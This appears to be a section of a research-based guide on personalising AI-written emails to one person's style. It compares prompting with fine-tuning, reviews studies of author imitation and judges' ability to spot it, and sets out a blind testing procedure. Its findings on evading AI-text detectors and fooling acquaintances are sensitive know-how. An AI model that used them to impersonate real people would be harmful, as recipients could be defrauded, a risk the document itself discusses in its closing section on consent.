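Salemi and Zamani (2024), in *Comparing Retrieval-Augmentation and Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, found that adding a person's retrieved texts to the prompt improved results by an average of 14.92% across seven datasets. Training an adapter for each person improved them by 1.07%, and doing both improved them by 15.98%. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning scored much higher than prompting on very short texts. With Qwen3-8B, word overlap with the person's real text was 46.1 for fine-tuning and 37.2 for prompting on paper titles, and 38.8 and 33.7 on tweets. The gap was smaller on headlines, at 11.4 and 10.5.

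The amount of text is one likely reason. Salemi and Zamani found that training helped more when a person had more data, and they recommended prompting for people with little data. Zhang and colleagues trained on up to 50 texts per author.

The result also depends on whether DITTO and prompting with examples run on the same model. DITTO did better when both ran on Mistral 7B, but it did worse than Claude 3 Sonnet with examples in its prompt. The first comparison matters more to someone who must keep everything on a laptop.

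In Bornschein and colleagues' results for 30 examples, prompting's lead over fine-tuning shrank as the model grew, from 10 points with the smallest model to 4 with the middle one and 2 with the largest. Adding fine-tuning to prompting can also make up for a model's smaller size. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 69% with both methods, compared with 65% for the 27-billion-parameter model with prompting alone. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much stronger model, reached 73% from examples in its prompt, about the same as the 27-billion-parameter model with both methods.

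A model's default style may also be so strong that examples can't override it. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) reports that models respond less well to examples of an unfamiliar pattern after being trained to follow instructions, and suggests strong priors as one possible cause. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found a similar effect in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* when they deliberately trained models towards one side of disagreements about values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models became steadily worse at taking the other side when told to.

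Mostly, those models could no longer recognise which answer fitted the other side. A little training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability. Style imitation may fail for a different reason, because GPT-4o could identify an author's text nine times in ten but still could not write like that author. Even so, the harder a company has trained its model towards one polite voice, the more fine-tuning probably has to undo. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models as AI and only 3% of those from fine-tuned models.

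Finally, which method does better depends on what is measured. *InterviewSim* (2026) used Qwen3-8B to imitate people from their interviews, either with 100 examples in the prompt or with an adapter trained on about 1,375 answers per person. The adapters came closer to the person's personality (77.8% similarity, against 74.8% with the prompt), but more of their answers contradicted what the person had said (16.6%, against 13.8%). For the manager, these results favor the prompt, because a draft with the wrong deadline is worse than a slightly stiff one.

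### Choosing by the number of examples

Cost is rarely the obstacle to fine-tuning a model for a single person. At $25 per million tokens, ten passes over the manager's five emails would cost about ten cents. The effort goes into testing settings, reading drafts from each checkpoint and repeating all this when a better model appears. *Catch Me If You Can?* cites cost at scale and the small number of texts that most people supply as its reasons for avoiding fine-tuning altogether.

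Privacy is a more serious concern. Prompting sends the person's texts to whoever runs the model, but the person can stop sending them. Training can store the texts in the model's weights, and *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) cites the risk that a model memorises personal information as a reason not to train on it. A description contains fewer private facts but is itself a profile of the person, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues say that inferring one requires explicit consent.

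In the table, E marks entries based on the experiments described so far, and J marks entries based on judgement. Much of the evidence comes from simulated users or from tasks other than email.

| | One example | Five | Ten | Fifty or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with | The example in a prompt, plus one or two questions to the person (J) | All five in the prompt of a strong model (E), with a description the person has checked (J) | About five varied texts in the prompt (J); with a small model, training instead (E) | Fine-tuning (E for short texts), with examples kept in the training prompts (J for style) |
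| Cost | One model call per draft (E) | The same, plus many calls to infer the description (E) | As for five; training takes 2 to 15 minutes on one data-centre GPU (E) | Modest for training (E); more for testing the settings (J) |
| Privacy | The model's provider receives one text (J) | The provider receives five texts and a profile (J) | Training may store names and facts in the weights (E) | The same, with more to store; best done on one's own machine (J) |
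| Can the person inspect and correct it? | They can change the example, but can't see what the model took from it (J) | Yes for the description (E), no for what the model takes from the examples (J) | As for five with a prompt; not directly after training (J) | Only by reading drafts and training again (J) |
| Access to weights | Not needed (E) | Not needed (E) | Needed only for training (E) | Needed, unless the provider offers fine-tuning (E) |

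The columns show the number of texts of one kind written for one audience. Fifty sent emails, ten to each of five very different groups, belong in the column for ten.

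## Testing the result on real writers and with the person

Most of the preference scores so far come from simulated users, who write from a list of preferences. Because real writers have no such list, researchers check whether the output resembles other texts by the same person, and the results are much worse by that standard.

### Fifty bloggers and the level of a stranger

In April 2026, *Theory-Grounded Evaluation Exposes the Authorship Gap in LLM Personalization* compared four prompting methods on 50 bloggers. The model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote five posts per blogger with each method, 1,000 in all. The first prompt contained only a neutral summary of the topic. The second added five of the blogger's posts, and the third added a style profile inferred from up to ten posts. The fourth added a few of the blogger's posts, figures such as average sentence length, and posts by other bloggers as examples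 of what not to imitate.

The table shows how similar each method's posts were to the blogger's real ones, measured with LUAR embeddings of five posts at a time. The last column is the share of posts that a judge model, GLM-4 32B, classified as ones the blogger could have written.

| Posts compared with the blogger's own | LUAR similarity | Judged same author |
|---|---|---|
| Other posts by the same blogger | 0.756 | 30% |
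| Posts by a different blogger | 0.626 | 7% |
| Five examples | 0.508 | 31% |
| Style profile | 0.502 | 29% |
| Examples and contrasts | 0.494 | 36% |
| Topic only | 0.484 | 22% |

The figure of 0.626 is the floor. It is the average similarity between posts by two bloggers paired at random, neither of whom was trying to sound like the other. Every method scored below it, so by this measure a stranger's posts would pass for the blogger's more easily than any of the imitations. If the floor is 0% and the blogger's own level is 100%, the five examples scored

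(0.508 − 0.626) / (0.756 − 0.626) ≈ −91%

and the topic alone scored −109%.

The examples did have an effect. LUAR separated generated posts that imitated the same blogger from those that imitated different bloggers with an AUC of 0.918 when it compared the generated posts only with one another. When it compared them with real posts, the AUC for distinguishing the right blogger from a wrong one was only 0.632. The model wrote differently for each blogger, but always in styles far from human blogging.

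The judge accepted only 30% of the bloggers' real posts, a smaller share than it accepted from the method with contrasts, so its verdicts can't show that any method has reached the level of the real author.

*PersonalBench* followed in August 2026. It has the same author, Yash Ganpat Sawant, and the same bloggers and results, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It does add some cautions. LUAR never saw machine-written text in training. The bloggers wrote spontaneously, while the model followed an instruction to write two or three paragraphs, so some of the gap may come from that difference in format. No people checked the verdicts.

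Its sample texts show the problem more clearly than the scores do. One blogger marked an anniversary with a list of links to posts from a year earlier. The model, working from a profile, opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how time flies. It matched the blogger's informal tone but missed the habit of linking to old posts.

### Stronger models

The experiment used a compressed version of Qwen 3 32B, a mid-sized model. GLM-4 32B also stayed below the floor when tested as a writer on ten of the bloggers. The comparative study of November 2026, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested stronger models on 100 Amazon reviewers: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek 3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and two versions of GPT-5.2.

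Its average distances convert to the same kind of scale, with 0% for reviews by different people and 100% for reviews by the same person. Gemini scored about 41%, Claude −3%, and the other four between −44% and −68%. Gemini's lead came largely from copying whole sentences out of the examples. Claude, the best of the models that didn't copy heavily, was about as close to the reviewer as a random stranger would be. The reviews were longer than the blog posts and the reviewers were unusually consistent, so the two sets of percentages are only roughly comparable.

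The models' imitations were also further from a reviewer's own texts when those texts differed more from one another, with rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.66 for five of the six models. An unusual style made no reliable difference. A manager who writes consistently is therefore a good candidate for imitation, even if their style is unusual.

The researchers ran this test in December 2025 and January 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated it with the models of late 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that models still have recognisable styles of their own. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. None of these texts imitated an individual, so the result applies to how models write by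 default. But classifiers could also pick out imitations by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, as described earlier. Stronger models have come closer to the level of a stranger, but there is no good evidence yet that any has reached the level of the person without copying.

Models have improved much faster at recognizing who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, one at a time and with no list of candidates, and it identified the reviewer for 55% of them. It did well only on people whose writing was probably in its training data, and the manager may not be one of them.

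### Every preference met, and still the wrong voice

On PLUME, PROSE combined with examples scored 88% on the normalised scale. This is compatible with the −91% measured with LUAR because the two scales have different endpoints. On PLUME, 100% is the score of a model writing with the true list of preferences, while with LUAR it is the score of the person's own writing. A model could therefore score 100% on PLUME and still score below 0% with LUAR.

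Suppose the manager's list has the four preferences used earlier: put the request first, leave out pleasantries, stay under seventy words and sign with an initial. The model writes:

> Please proceed without me on Thursday, as I will be with a client until four. Should the budget be discussed, kindly defer it, and I will contact you on Friday.
>
> R

The manager would have written:

> Go ahead without me Thursday. I'm with the client till four. If the budget comes up, park it and I'll ring you Friday.
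>
> R

Both emails meet all four preferences and contain the same facts, but the first still reads like a letter from a bank. The list doesn't cover contractions, "park it" or the missing "on" before "Thursday", and the model uses its default style for anything a list doesn't cover.

Those small habits add up. Suppose each of the four listed features triples the odds that the manager wrote a draft, which multiplies them by 3⁴ = 81. The draft also has sixty unlisted features, such as how often it uses "as" or "the", and each is 10% more probable in the model's writing than in the manager's. If the features are independent, these sixty together divide the odds by 1.1⁶⁰ ≈ 304. The evidence then favours the model by almost four to one, even though the draft met every stated preference.

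Trait matches and stylistic similarity were also nearly uncorrelated in the blog experiment. Across the 1,000 posts, a post's LUAR similarity to the blogger's writing had a correlation of only 0.013 with the share of the blogger's listed traits found in the post. Both measures are noisy for single posts, which would hide a weak relationship, but a strong one should have been visible.

### Judges who know the writer

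A low LUAR score need not bother the manager if colleagues can't tell the difference. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) tested whether people can, by having judges choose between a person's real replies and simulated ones. Five strangers chose the best simulations at least as often as the real replies. Seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often, significantly more than the best simulation. These are too few judges to settle much, but one would expect acquaintances to choose the real replies more often, since a stranger can only judge whether a reply sounds human.

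Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, tested imitation in live, blind chats with judges who knew the person being imitated. The judges mistook a fine-tuned model with a memory of the person's life for the real person in 44% of chats, compared with 25% for the best method that used prompts alone. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which summarises the experiment, the best predictors of whether a judge noticed the imitation were how often the judge and the person texted each other and how much the judge had used AI before.

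Both experiments used a history of private messages, which contains far more text than five emails. Chat also gives an imitation more chances to fail, because a friend can ask about something only the real person would know.

### Their own style or a better one

In the DITTO study, 16 people compared emails written for them in a blind test and mostly preferred the ones from the method trained on their own examples. But larger studies suggest that people are also happy to send text that isn't quite in their style, so the person may not want a perfect imitation.

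In Baumler and colleagues' study, 81 participants edited generic AI drafts of personal texts. Afterward, 58 said they would like to work that way in future when style matters, 20 said they would rather write alone, and three said they would use the drafts unedited. Those who preferred to write alone cared more than the others about the drafts' lack of originality, but both groups considered style about equally important. Many edits reflected personal taste rather than correcting mistakes, such as changing "cozy" to "comfortable" or adding a cliché.

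*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) comes closest to giving writers a direct choice between their own text and a better one. Writers wrote a paragraph giving their opinion, then edited an AI version until they were satisfied with it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. These results are about getting a point across and might not hold for a wedding speech.

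In *It was 80% me, 20% AI* (2024), 19 professional writers tried personalised and ordinary AI tools. They liked the personalised ones, but wanted personalisation to help them grow as writers as well as produce text like theirs. The 30 readers in the study could not tell which texts had involved AI.

None of these studies measured how people weigh likeness against quality when offered a draft in their own style. For the manager, it is safest to treat "sounds like me" and "I would send this" as separate questions. They are easy to confuse. When Chakrabarty and colleagues had expert writers judge passages by prompted models, ratings of style and quality had a correlation of 0.64. For fine-tuned models the correlation was only 0.39, perhaps because the experts no longer marked a passage down on both counts for sounding like AI.

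### Checking with the person

A simulated manager would be a poor substitute in this test. When Gröner and Chiou gave simulated users and real people the same job of adapting summaries for children, the simulated users' versions averaged 157 tokens and the people's 88. Here is a procedure for the real one:

1. Collect new occasions for writing that played no part in the learning. Note the facts of each in neutral words.
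2. For some of them, have the manager write the email before seeing any draft.
3. Generate a personalised draft and a generic draft from the same notes. Keep the first attempt each time, because picking the best one would flatter the method.
4. Show the texts in pairs, without labels and in random order. Some pairs set the personalised draft against the generic one, and others set it against the manager's own email.
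5. For each pair, ask which text sounds more like the manager and which one they would send.
6. Show the manager the inferred description and let them correct it. Then compare drafts from the old and new versions in further blind pairs.
7. Include a few occasions unlike the examples, and count them separately.
8. Repeat a shorter version every few months, or when the manager changes jobs.

Neutral notes matter because the person's own phrasing in a prompt reveals their style. *PersonalBench* tested posts written without any examples of the blogger's writing. The judge accepted 50% of them as the blogger's when the prompt was the first sentence of a real post, and 22% when it was a neutral summary.

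The personalised draft should win clearly against generic drafts, but winning half the time against the manager's own emails would be an excellent result on the first question. People remember what they wrote, so it helps to leave a gap of several weeks and to use old sent emails that were not among the examples. A colleague who knows the manager's writing could also judge.

The sixth step has little research behind it. Letting people edit an AI's written inferences about them improved predictions of their choices about films and moral dilemmas, but nobody seems to have tested this with a description of writing style. The closest work is *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose system lets people save tone settings for particular recipients and situations and reuse them. Among 16 participants, reuse cut the time needed to set up later emails by 58.5%. But the participants chose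 these settings themselves rather than correcting a model's guess.

A correction can also be wrong, so the manager should test it blind. In Lai and colleagues' study of when people want drafting help, a rule built from what participants said mattered to them predicted 57.7% of their choices, compared with 61.3% for a rule built from their actual choices.

For the seventh step, the manager might write to a new supplier or send condolences, since "leave out pleasantries" does the most harm in these cases. Even one email can need more than one tone. A participant interviewed for *PersonaMail* wanted an equipment request to open informally and then justify the cost formally.

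When rechecking the system, the manager should write the comparison texts without AI help. Baumler and colleagues found that AI drafts that people had edited were closer in style to other people's edited drafts than to the editors' own unaided writing. If the comparison texts were lightly edited drafts from the manager's sent folder, the system would seem to improve each year because the manager's emails were becoming more like its output.

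### How many blind pairs

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) is a real example of a test with too few trials. The researchers built a chat system from ten years of one author's messages. In each round, a friend or colleague chatted with the author and the system together, then guessed which was the author. They were right in 13 of 20 rounds (65%). Random guessing would give a result at least this far from 50%, in either direction, 26% of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the system might be almost undetectable or quite easy to spot.

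Suppose the manager truly prefers the personalised draft in 65% of pairs. The usual standard is a 5% risk of seeing a preference where there is none, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of pairs is then roughly

n ≈ [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / (0.65 − 0.5)]² ≈ 85

Here 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. Because wins come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives about 90.

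| Pairs | Wins needed | Chance of detecting a true 65% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 25% |
| 40 | 27 | 44% |
| 60 | 39 | 56% |
| 90 | 55 | 81% |

Ninety pairs is a lot for one person to judge, and tired judges are careless. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 of the 64 people who finished their study because they rushed through ten summaries in under five minutes. The manager could judge two pairs each working day and finish in nine weeks. They should fix the total in advance, since stopping as soon as the count looks good makes a false result more likely. Each pair should also be for a different email, because judging the same email repeatedly adds little evidence.

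Twenty pairs are enough if the preference is strong. A method with a true win rate of 80% has an 80% chance of reaching the 15 wins required. If it wins fewer than 15, the manager can conclude that the advantage is probably smaller than that, but not that it is zero. For one person's emails, an advantage too small to show up in twenty pairs may not justify training a model.

### Consent and impersonation

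The manager can agree to the use of their own emails, but an archive also contains other people's messages. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants now connect to personal message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was on behalf of the conversation partners, who had never agreed to it. Learning only from texts the manager wrote reduces this problem, though an email can still repeat what a colleague said in confidence.

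Readers have an interest too. Baumler and colleagues point out that removing signs of AI from a text, or not disclosing that AI was used, makes it harder for readers to know whom they are dealing with.

Anyone who obtains the same five emails can use them to write as the manager. *PersonalBench* presents its low scores as a reason to worry less about this. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* disagrees, because fooling a recipient is much easier than fooling an authorship test. It cites criminal cases from before language models in which perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style, and warns of fraudulent messages that appear to come from a manager or relative. In the *IMPersona* chats, even a small model that anyone can download often fooled people who knew the target, which supports the greater concern.
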